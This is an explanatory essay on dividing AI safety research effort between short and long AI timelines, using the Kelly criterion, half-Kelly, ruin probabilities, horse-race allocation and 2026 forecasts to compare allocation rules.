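# Ruin avoidance as a guide to dividing AI safety effort between short and long timelines

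## Dividing safety effort when the arrival date of advanced AI is unknown

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. The people who do and fund this work have limited time and money, and they don't know when advanced AI will arrive. Some projects help only if powerful AI is still many years off, while others are useful in the next year or two and lose much of their value after that. Choosing between them would be fairly easy if the date were known. Since nobody knows it, they have to decide how much effort to give to each possibility.

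Gamblers and insurers also commit limited capital under uncertainty, and they have rules for doing it without going broke. The best known is the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of capital to stake on a favourable bet. Insurers hold reserves large enough to keep the probability of insolvency below a chosen limit. Either rule can lead to smaller stakes than choosing by average gain would. A safety funder is not obviously in a gambler's position, so this caution may not carry over to AI safety, even though people in the field already speak of hedging and catastrophe.

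### Timelines, and work that fits them

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People often give a single year as their timeline, usually the median, which is the date by which they think transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation drastically. In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and the upheaval is likely to disrupt those that mature afterwards.

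Short-timeline work is safety work that is useful mainly if transformative AI comes within a few years. Examples include drafting an AI company's internal rules for halting a dangerous training run and planning how to control the next generation of models with existing techniques. Neither has to wait for a new science or a new generation of researchers. The drawback is that such work is fitted to current companies, models and laws, and may become less useful as they change.

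Long-timeline work is useful mainly if transformative AI comes later. Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students, doing foundational research and rising through the ranks of a government. Most of these achieve less than quicker options over three years, but they can do far better over fifteen because some of them compound. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of "AI governance", which now has hundreds of practitioners.

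Much safety work falls between short-timeline and long-timeline work. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from plan to real influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so a book begun now has roughly a four-in-five chance of being in time to matter. Persuading the US government to adopt a policy could be useful on almost any timeline.

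### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts differ enormously, partly because forecasters are dating different events.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading advocate of short timelines. He forecasts the arrival of an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". As Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

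A larger panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, drew on a survey from April and May. The survey asked when more than half of the panel would agree that there is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

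It is easy to miss the word "supposing" there. Multiplying the 80% through gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, since medians taken across a panel need not multiply neatly.)

Then, in the autumn, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted large changes in several prominent forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

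Five days later, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, responded. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo's median for essentially the same event had been 2030. The group had already moved its medians earlier by about a year and a half in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April.

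These percentages assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a planner has to adjust them for the chance of one. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 would lower a 50% forecast of arrival by then to 40%.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. His main point is that METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually dispute a separate claim, that superhuman AI researchers would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. He also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work as much as 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models, and by Tadepalli's calculation the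 answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The gap between these estimates affects how much weight the November forecasts deserve.

At the end of November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who has long expected later dates. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. So even a researcher well known for long timelines now sees about a one in five chance of drastic change within about two years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had been too slow, which makes early dates look even harder to dismiss.

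Some of the widest disagreement about timelines is over how late advanced AI might arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three used a shared model with their own settings and adjustments. Their 10th percentiles all fell between January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. They could therefore agree that the next year or so deserved attention and still disagree about whether a twenty-year research programme would have time to finish.

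A safety planner also has to decide which event to plan around. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the real deadline for safety work. Most published forecasts instead estimate when AI will reach a capability, so a planner has to guess the time between the two.

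### Whose ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. In AI safety, the word can refer to the world, a funder or the safety field, and it matters a great deal which one is meant.

For the world, ruin means existential catastrophe, such as a permanent takeover by misaligned AI. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview published the same week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. This second estimate is much higher than the first. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive differs from a forecast of catastrophe because the technology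 can arrive without causing one.

For a funder, ruin means losing its capital. If a foundation spends its whole endowment on projects designed for transformative AI arriving in 2027, and it still hasn't arrived by 2030, the foundation will have no money left for the years when the danger is greatest.

For the AI safety field, ruin means losing its people or its credibility. Ord worries that forecasts naming a specific year could damage that credibility. If the year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the forecasters and their wider community. He expects some of this to happen in 2027 because so many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. The damage would become ruin in the strict sense only if researchers left and governments stopped listening for good.

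Arguments about ruin go wrong when they use a premise about one kind of loss, such as a funder running out of money, to support a conclusion about another, such as existential catastrophe. "Never run a serious risk of ruin" is good advice to a gambler, because a gambler with no capital cannot place the next bet, however favourable. A safety funder who follows it to the letter will hold money back, and if AI then causes an existential catastrophe, the unspent money will be worthless. The opposite mistake is to reason that because existential catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, the field should devote all its resources to preparing for the earliest arrival dates. If advanced AI takes fifteen years to arrive, that policy may leave the funder out of money and the field with few trained people, which could make the catastrophe more likely.

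### A hundred units of effort

Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort to commit, where a unit might be one researcher's work for a year. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving within 3 years, a 35% chance of arriving in 3 to 10 years, and a 40% chance of arriving later. These numbers are illustrative. The 25% is higher than Ord's estimate in March (his interval implies about 10%) and much lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate in November.

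The standard way to compare uses of a unit is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say that a unit of short-timeline work does 10 points of good if AI arrives within 3 years and 2 points otherwise. A unit of long-timeline work does nothing in the early case, 4 points of good in the middle case and 8 in the late one. These values are invented too. Then:

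- Short-timeline work: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0
- Long-timeline work: 0.25 × 0 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.40 × 8 = 4.6

Long-timeline work comes out ahead. But if the chance of early arrival rises from 25% to 40%, and the other two chances shrink proportionally to 28% and 32%, short-timeline work leads with 5.2, against about 3.7 for long-timeline work. Informed forecasters disagree by well over 15 percentage points, so the comparison is fragile.

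If every unit of effort did as much good as the one before, maximising expected value would mean putting all 100 units into whichever type of work had the higher expected value per unit, however small the difference. With the original numbers, all the effort would go to long-timeline work, leaving a 25% chance that AI arrives before any of it has done any good. In practice, the tenth team on a problem usually adds less than the first. When returns diminish like this, maximising expected value can also mean spreading effort across possible arrival dates. How widely to spread it depends on how fast returns fall and how much a unit can achieve in each case.

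That 25% chance of wasted effort is different from a 25% chance of the world's ruin, although such a risk can lead people to talk of ruin. If early arrival carried, say, a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of early arrival followed by catastrophe would be 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, and the funder's 100 units could have removed only part of that 5%. Wasting the effort would not necessarily ruin the funder, who may have other money, or the field, whose researchers may still be at work.

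Still, there may be a good reason for the unease. Mowshowitz holds that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback. Most people would agree, but a fallback uses units that could have gone to the option with the highest expected value, so someone has to decide how many it is worth. Would aiming to avoid ruin lead to a different split of the 100 units than maximising expected value?

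## The Kelly criterion, half-Kelly and the risk of large losses

Avoiding ruin and maximising expected value conflict even in a simple repeated gamble. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make a bet that pays even money and that she wins 60% of the time. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so to maximise her expected capital she should stake everything each time. But then a single loss wipes her out, and her chance of getting through ten bets is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If she only wants to avoid going broke, she can refuse to bet, but then she earns nothing. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calls these extremes "bold" and "timid" betting and finds neither attractive. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards, sized his own bets by a rule that falls between the two.

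### Growth and the size of the stake

That rule, the Kelly criterion, is to stake the fraction of your capital that maximises the expected logarithm of your capital. Kelly (1956) arrived at it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* through a problem in communication theory. He imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do, and asked how much the gambler should bet on them if the wire is sometimes wrong.

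The derivation is short. Write p for the chance of winning, b for the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, and f for the fraction of capital staked. A win multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins, her capital is therefore her starting capital times

(1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^(n−W).

Take the logarithm of this and divide by n, and the result is her average growth per bet. As n increases, the law of large numbers brings the share of wins, W/n, closer and closer to p, so her growth per bet approaches

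g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This curve has a single peak, at the point where its slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves bf = pb − (1 − p), so the best stake is

f* = p − (1 − p)/b.

If f* is zero or negative, the bet isn't favourable and the gambler should leave it alone. Ziemba and MacLean (2011), in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, give an easier form to remember, "edge over odds": the expected profit per dollar, pb − (1 − p), divided by b. (Bets on several outcomes of which only one can happen, such as the horses in a race, need a different formula.)

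The function g(f) is both the growth rate that a long series of bets will approach and the expected logarithm of the factor by which a single bet multiplies the gambler's capital. Both readings give the same stake, but they suggest quite different reasons for choosing it.

For the even-money bet won 60% of the time, f* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of whatever she has at the time. Her capital then grows by about 2.0% a bet and takes about 34 bets to double. Here is how other stakes compare, by direct calculation:

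| Stake | Growth per bet | Median capital after 100 bets | Mean capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half-Kelly) | 1.5% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | 7.5 times | 51 times |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.2% | 0.8 times | 2,200 times |
| 100% | total loss | 0 | 83 million times |

The last two columns show why the choice of goal matters. Raising the stake from 20% to 40% multiplies the mean by more than forty, but the median gambler ends with less than she started with. Nearly all of that mean comes from a few very lucky runs. In this game, growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, and a gambler who keeps staking more will eventually lose almost everything, even though every bet is in her favour.

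The growth curve is fairly flat near its peak. Staking c times the Kelly amount, called fractional Kelly when c is below 1, gives roughly 2c − c² of the maximum growth. This is three quarters at c = ½ and zero at c = 2. The approximation becomes exact in the limit of very small, very frequent bets. In the 60% game, half-Kelly keeps 74.7% of the maximum growth, and double Kelly gives growth just under zero.

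An error of 10 points in either direction therefore reduces the gambler's growth by about a quarter, and an error of 20 points eliminates it. Staking too much is still the worse mistake, because it exposes her to deeper losses. A 30% stake produces roughly the same growth as a 10% stake but puts three times as much of her capital at risk on every bet.

### The chance of a deep loss

In theory, a Kelly bettor never goes completely broke. Each loss takes a fifth of her remaining money, so even ten losses in a row would leave her with about 11% of her starting capital. This assumes that she can divide her money as finely as she likes and never bets borrowed money. Real money comes in cents, but Thorp notes that the chance of literally going bust is negligible if the smallest allowed bet is tiny compared with the gambler's bankroll.

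He therefore redefines ruin to mean that, for any positive sum, however small, the probability that the gambler has no more than that sum left approaches 1 as she keeps betting. Staking more than 39% of her money on each bet in the 60% game is ruinous by this definition, and staking 20% isn't. But someone who has lost 95% of her money may not care much about the distinction. For a Kelly bettor, ruin in practice means a loss so large that she has to stop playing or can no longer do what she wanted the money for.

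How likely is a loss of a given depth? Thorp treats the logarithm of capital as a random walk with average step m and variance s² per bet. The chance that capital ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is then approximately x^(2m/s²). To see what this means for fractional Kelly, take the limit of small, frequent bets with mean return μ and variance σ² per unit of time. The Kelly stake is μ/σ². At c times that stake, log capital drifts upwards at a rate of (μ²/σ²)(c − c²/2), with variance c²μ²/σ². Doubling the first and dividing by the second gives an exponent of 2/c − 1, so for any c below 2

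chance of ever falling to a fraction x = x^(2/c − 1).

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance is x. The gambler's capital has a one-in-two chance of halving at some point and a one-in-ten chance of falling to a tenth. At half-Kelly the exponent is 3, which lowers those chances to one in eight and one in a thousand. At double Kelly the exponent is zero, so a loss of any given depth is certain eventually.

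In the 60% game, the bets are too large for the formula to hold exactly, because one loss can take the gambler's bankroll well below half its starting value. A separate calculation puts her chance of ever losing half her starting bankroll between 40% and 50% at full Kelly, and between 9% and 12% at half-Kelly.

Half-Kelly therefore gives up a quarter of the growth and removes about three quarters of the risk of halving. That is a good trade for most people, and it gets better for deeper losses. Thorp's experience was that most cautious gamblers and investors who used full Kelly had large losses more often than they could comfortably bear, and so preferred to stake somewhat less. (Staking less also gives some protection if the odds are worse than the gambler believes.)

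These are chances of falling to some level at any time, so they include losses that the gambler later wins back. The finance professor William Ziemba, an advocate of Kelly betting, looks instead at gamblers' final wealth. His paper *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation, run 1,000 times, in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets. Every bet has an expected profit of 14%, at odds from even money to 5 to 1.

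| Result after 700 bets | Kelly | Half-Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median capital | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest capital in any run | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that lost half the capital or more | 84 | 10 |
| Runs that failed to make a profit | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that grew more than a hundredfold | 166 | 1 |

The $18 is a loss of more than 98%, after 700 favourable bets and without any borrowing. Half-Kelly made such results much rarer, but it also nearly eliminated the enormous gains. It reduced the median by more than half, because 25% less growth per bet compounds over 700 bets.

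The Kelly criterion can recommend staking nearly all of one's wealth, so it is not especially cautious. On an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, it recommends staking 98%. Ziemba and MacLean describe a real investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai, with an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling in two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but Pabrai put in 10%. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, regard the possibility of very large bets as the criterion's main disadvantage. The criterion rules out staking everything when there is some chance of losing it all, but it allows a stake of 97.5%, so it does not provide a general argument against concentrating resources.

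### Whether repetition justifies the rule

Kelly wrote that his reason for maximising the expected logarithm of capital, rather than capital itself, had "nothing to do with" how much the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. If two gamblers play forever, each staking a different fixed fraction of their capital, the one who stakes f* will with probability one eventually get ahead of the other and stay ahead.

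Kelly acknowledged two limits to this argument. If the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighed being broke against having a fortune. Kelly also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his gains add up without compounding. So Kelly's case for the logarithm depends on the game continuing indefinitely and the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings.

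The economist Paul Samuelson thought that even a very long game wasn't reason enough to follow the Kelly criterion. Samuelson (1979) opens *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big...* by conceding that someone who maximises mean log wealth, as a Kelly bettor does, will beat him with odds that approach certainty as the number of plays grows. He still refuses to bet that way, because he would rather act on his own taste for risk. The Kelly bettor will very probably be richer, but Samuelson might care a great deal about the small share of cases where she isn't.

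Samuelson had attacked a similar belief in an earlier paper. *Risk and Uncertainty* discusses someone who turns down a single favourable coin toss but says he would accept a hundred, because the law of large numbers would make him almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson points out that if losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 must hurt more, and a hundred tosses make that loss possible.

A worked case shows what Samuelson's objection amounts to. Economists describe a person's taste for risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. Suppose a gambler values wealth w at −1/w, so that she minds large losses more than someone with logarithmic utility does. Offered the 60% bet once, she does best to stake 10.1% of her capital. Now offer it to her n times. If she stakes a fraction f each time, her expected utility is proportional to

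−(0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f))^n.

The stake that minimizes the bracket is 10.1% for every n. She will therefore stay close to half-Kelly however long the series is, and by her own standards she is right to. In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson seems to have suggested that half-Kelly, or the −1/w utility function, describes real investors better than Kelly does, and he did not object to Kelly for being too cautious.

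A gambler who wants as much money as possible on average also bets the same way however many bets she will make. In the dialogue *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Garrett Baker at first expected such a gambler to bet cautiously early in a series, because money lost early can't earn anything later. He changed his mind after working backwards from the last bet. She should stake everything on that bet, so the money she brings to it is worth, on average, a fixed multiple of its amount. That makes the second-to-last bet just like the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. In any finite series, she maximizes her average winnings by staking everything every time, even though a long series will almost certainly leave her with nothing.

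The AI researcher Abram Demski (2021) argues more broadly, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, that nearly every good argument for Kelly assumes at some point that the value of money is logarithmic. He had once hoped that the assumption was unnecessary because a long enough series of bets would push any risk-averse gambler's choices towards those of a logarithmic one. He gave up the idea after learning of a result by the economist Jan Mossin, who showed that for a whole family of utility functions, including that of the −1/w gambler, the best policy over many bets is to treat each bet as if it were the last.

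Demski was replying to *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, in which SimonM (2021) argues that Kelly is about repeated bets. In one example, a stock either gains 50% or loses 40%, with equal chances. Its average return is positive, but one gain and one loss together turn a dollar into 90 cents. An investor who keeps only a tenth of her money in the stock, and rebalances after each move, ends up with slightly more than a dollar. Her policy is better in the long run than keeping everything in the stock, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of utility.

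SimonM and Demski are closer than their titles suggest. SimonM accepts that Kelly maximises logarithmic utility. The remaining argument is that, in practice, people rarely know their own utility functions but do know that they want to act in ways they can repeat without going broke. Demski still thinks Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, because other evidence suggests that most people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money. Their real disagreement is over whether a typical outcome deserves special weight.

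Demski argues against giving it that weight with a game of 100 fair coin flips. The gambler starts with $100 and gets back three times her stake on heads and nothing on tails. If she stakes half her money each time, heads doubles her capital and tails halves it, so with exactly 50 heads she finishes where she began. By Kelly's reasoning the policy is worthless. But 51 heads would leave her with $400 and 49 would leave her with $25. Each of these results is almost as likely as 50 heads, and they average $212.50. Someone who cares about average money has no reason to plan only for the middle case. Aiming for the best median result is also unsound as a general principle, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

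One might reply that this is less persuasive than Demski's point about Mossin, since most people would not choose to stake half.

But that reluctance is evidence about how people value money, so it supports Demski's account. On that account, people find the gamble unattractive because gaining $300 matters less to them than losing $75.

The physicist Ole Peters defends the logarithm on different grounds. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he argues that a person lives through one sequence of events, so she should average her growth over time instead of averaging her money over possible worlds. He acknowledges that this is mathematically equivalent to using logarithmic utility. Demski objects that choosing to average the growth rate, rather than something else, assumes the logarithm without saying so. Other long-run criteria give different answers, so repetition alone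 doesn't determine what a gambler should maximise. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average log growth by its standard deviation, and under this criterion the best stake on the same 60% bet is zero.

### One bet, and a finite series

Demski allows that Kelly suits people who want to end up richer than their rivals, a defence that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. SimonM lists a version of this among Kelly's advantages, saying that no other strategy can beat it more than half the time. That is nearly right over a long series of bets, but it is false for a single bet with a 60% chance of winning, because a rival who stakes everything finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. With two such bets, a rival who stakes slightly less than Kelly finishes ahead unless both bets win, which means 64% of the time. Thorp gives both cases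 in general form. He also considers a gambler who must turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets. A Kelly bettor cannot do this, because it requires staking everything every time.

Full Kelly's long-run advantage can also take a very long time to appear. Thorp compares full Kelly with half-Kelly on an even-money bet won 51% of the time. After 10,000 bets, the full-Kelly gambler's expected lead is only half a standard deviation, so she has about a 69% chance of being ahead. Raising that to about 98% takes 160,000 bets. A bigger edge shortens the wait, but a long-run guarantee is of little use without an estimate of how long the wait will be.

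For most utility functions, lengthening a series of bets makes unlikely outcomes more important. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) show this in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* for investors who take the same proportional risks at every level of wealth. Over a long horizon, each investor's expected utility comes to depend almost entirely on one pattern of good and bad periods. That pattern is improbably lucky for investors who are less risk-averse than a logarithmic investor, and improbably unlucky for those who are more risk-averse. It is the typical pattern, the one Kelly planned for, only for a logarithmic investor.

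They also find that each of these investors holds the portfolio a Kelly bettor would hold if she believed the odds were different. In the 60% game, the −1/w gambler stakes 10.1%, as would a Kelly bettor who thought her chance of winning was only 55%. Eden and her colleagues take no position on whether people should give rare events so much weight. But their result confirms the mathematical part of Samuelson's complaint and shows that a long horizon gives no general reason to ignore the tails.

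On a finite series of bets, then, Samuelson and Demski have the better argument. SimonM's advice is still useful to someone who faces many independent, compounding bets and can't say exactly what she wants from the money. In the comments on SimonM's post, John Wentworth points out that many high-frequency traders' bets don't compound, because their opportunities have limited capacity, so twice the capital wouldn't let them bet twice as much. Their returns add instead of multiplying, so Kelly isn't the best policy for them.

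A bet that can't be repeated has no long run. The formula still gives 20% for the 60% bet, but only the value the gambler puts on each possible result can justify that stake. If doubling her money would benefit her as much as halving it would hurt her, however much she starts with, her utility is logarithmic and 20% is exactly right. If a second dollar is worth as much to her as the first, she should stake everything. If a large loss would hurt her badly, 10% may be plenty.

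## Splitting effort in proportion to probability

A safety funder has several possible arrival dates to prepare for, and transformative AI will first arrive on only one of them. Kelly's 1956 paper solved a similar problem for a gambler who can back several horses in a race that only one will win. Applied to arrival dates, his solution is the proportional rule, which gives each possible date a share of effort equal to its probability.

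### The horse race

Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on a race, putting a fraction b_i of it on horse i. That horse wins with probability p_i and pays o_i dollars for every dollar staked on it. If it wins, she loses the money she put on the other horses and ends with o_i × b_i times her starting capital. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of that factor, which splits into two sums:

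Σ p_i ln(o_i b_i) = Σ p_i ln b_i + Σ p_i ln o_i.

She can't control the second sum. To maximize the first, she moves money between horses until one more dollar would help equally on any of them, which happens when p_i/b_i is the same for every horse. The probabilities and the fractions each add up to 1, so b_i = p_i.

The Kelly bettor's stakes don't depend on the odds, and Kelly remarked with some surprise that the gambler "ignores the posted odds". Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, give an example with three horses. Their chances of winning are 10%, 30% and 60%, and they pay 100, 10 and 1.5 dollars per dollar staked. The Kelly bettor stakes 10%, 30% and 60% of her money on them, and would stake the same if the first horse paid 1,000 dollars instead of 100.

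Most of her money is on the favourite, which loses ten cents per dollar on average. She backs it because it pays out in the case where her other bets fail. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, describes such bets as hedges against losses on the others. (Staking everything is only right if the odds are generous enough. If the track takes a large enough cut, she should keep some cash.)

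If the three arrival periods in the earlier example are the horses, the funder splits its 100 units 25/35/40, matching the periods' probabilities.

### The same split from expected value

It isn't obvious what a safety funder's "capital" would be after the race, or why she should care about its logarithm. But she can reach the same split without borrowing anything from gambling. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the effort aimed at a period adds the same amount to the chance of success if AI arrives then. With x_i units aimed at period i, that chance is a + c ln x_i, where a and c are constants. The overall chance of success is then

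Σ p_i (a + c ln x_i) = a + c Σ p_i ln x_i.

This is the same as Kelly's first sum, so the best split is again proportional to probability. The funder is maximising plain expected value and doesn't need to be risk-averse.

If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, for example, c is about 0.072. At the 25/35/40 split, one more unit adds about 0.07 percentage points to the overall chance of success, whichever period it goes to. If the funder moved ten units from the late period to the early one, an extra unit in the late period would add nearly twice as much as one in the early period, and she would want to move some back.

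The funder's logarithm describes how hard the problem is, while Kelly's describes how money compounds or how much the gambler values it. A funder who uses the proportional rule because of diminishing returns has therefore not shown that caution is worthwhile, and she would need a separate argument for spreading her effort more widely.

The two problems have different solutions when success matters more in some periods than in others. Let k_i, the importance of period i, be the good that a doubling of effort does if AI arrives then. It could be high because there is more risk to remove, or because the future would be worth more if the work succeeded. The funder now maximises Σ p_i k_i ln x_i, so her shares are proportional to p_i × k_i. If a doubling is worth 2 in the early period, 1 in the middle and 0.5 in the late one, the products are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and the split becomes about 48/33/19.

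Importance multiplies the logarithm, so it doesn't cancel as the odds did. The odds are inside the logarithm, where they only add a constant. In safety work, productivity plays the same role as the odds. If researchers preparing for early arrival get twice as much done because they can experiment on existing systems, x becomes 2x. This adds a constant ln 2 to the logarithm and leaves the best split unchanged.

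Forethought, the research organisation that published Ord's essay, tried to estimate part of k in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Two authors separately guessed how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover and AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One gave 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is a near-best future, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. If those dates stand for the three periods, and doubling effort removes the same amount of takeover risk in each, the middle period gets 46 or 47 of the 100 units under either set of guesses. The authors say they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

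### How fast returns diminish

Ferguson and Gilstein also solve the race for gamblers who value money differently, and the same algebra covers other kinds of returns to effort. If the value of x units grows as x^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to p_i^(1/(1−γ)), assuming equal importance. Square-root returns (γ = ½) give shares proportional to p². For the example, the results are:

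| Returns to effort | Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure falls as 1/x | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| Logarithmic | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Square root | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| x^0.8 | 6 | 32 | 62 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more the funder should concentrate on the likeliest period. With linear returns, she is like Kelly's gambler who can't reinvest his winnings, and she should put everything on the best single option. Slowly diminishing returns also magnify the effect of differences in importance. With k = (2, 1, 0.5), the early period gets 48 units under logarithmic returns, 61 under square-root returns and all 100 under linear returns.

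In all of these cases, the first unit of effort does at least as much good as any later one. But some projects need a minimum effort before they achieve anything, so their returns are S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, cite a study of 4,274 lines of business in which the probability of obtaining any patent followed this shape as research spending rose. They show that a small enough budget should go entirely to one project. As the budget grows, the best plan for two identical projects eventually becomes an equal split, and the switch can be sudden, halving the first project's funding.

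Suppose x units give a success chance of x²/(x² + 80²) in whichever period they target, so that 80 units give an even chance. Putting all 100 units on the late period gives an overall chance of about 24%. The proportional split gives only 16%, because none of its three parts is large enough to give a good chance of success. With 300 units, spreading is better, because 100 on each period gives 61% while putting all 300 on the late period gives 37%.

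No simple formula gives the best way to divide effort among many projects with S-shaped returns. Udell and Boyd, in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate, though their algorithm can find good solutions in practice. A funder with only three periods to consider can compare the options by hand.

### Effort by other people

The analysis so far assumes that the funder works alone. But other people will also work on safety, and there will be more of their work to build on if AI arrives late. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) to argue for more attention to early arrival. He reasoned that under logarithmic returns, the value of one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

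Let r_i be the effort that others will have put into period i by the time it matters. The funder then maximises Σ p_i ln(r_i + x_i), and another unit on period i is worth p_i/(r_i + x_i). Suppose others will supply 100 units for the early period, 400 for the middle and 2,000 for the late one. Before she spends anything, the values of a unit are:

- Within 3 years: 0.25/100 = 0.0025
- 3 to 10 years: 0.35/400 = 0.0009
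- Later: 0.40/2,000 = 0.0002

After all 100 of her units have gone to the early period, one more unit there would be worth 0.25/200, or about 0.0013, which is more than it would be worth in either of the other periods. So her best split is 100/0/0, although early arrival is the least likely. She would need about 186 units before any should go to the middle period, and 2,500 before any should go to the late one.

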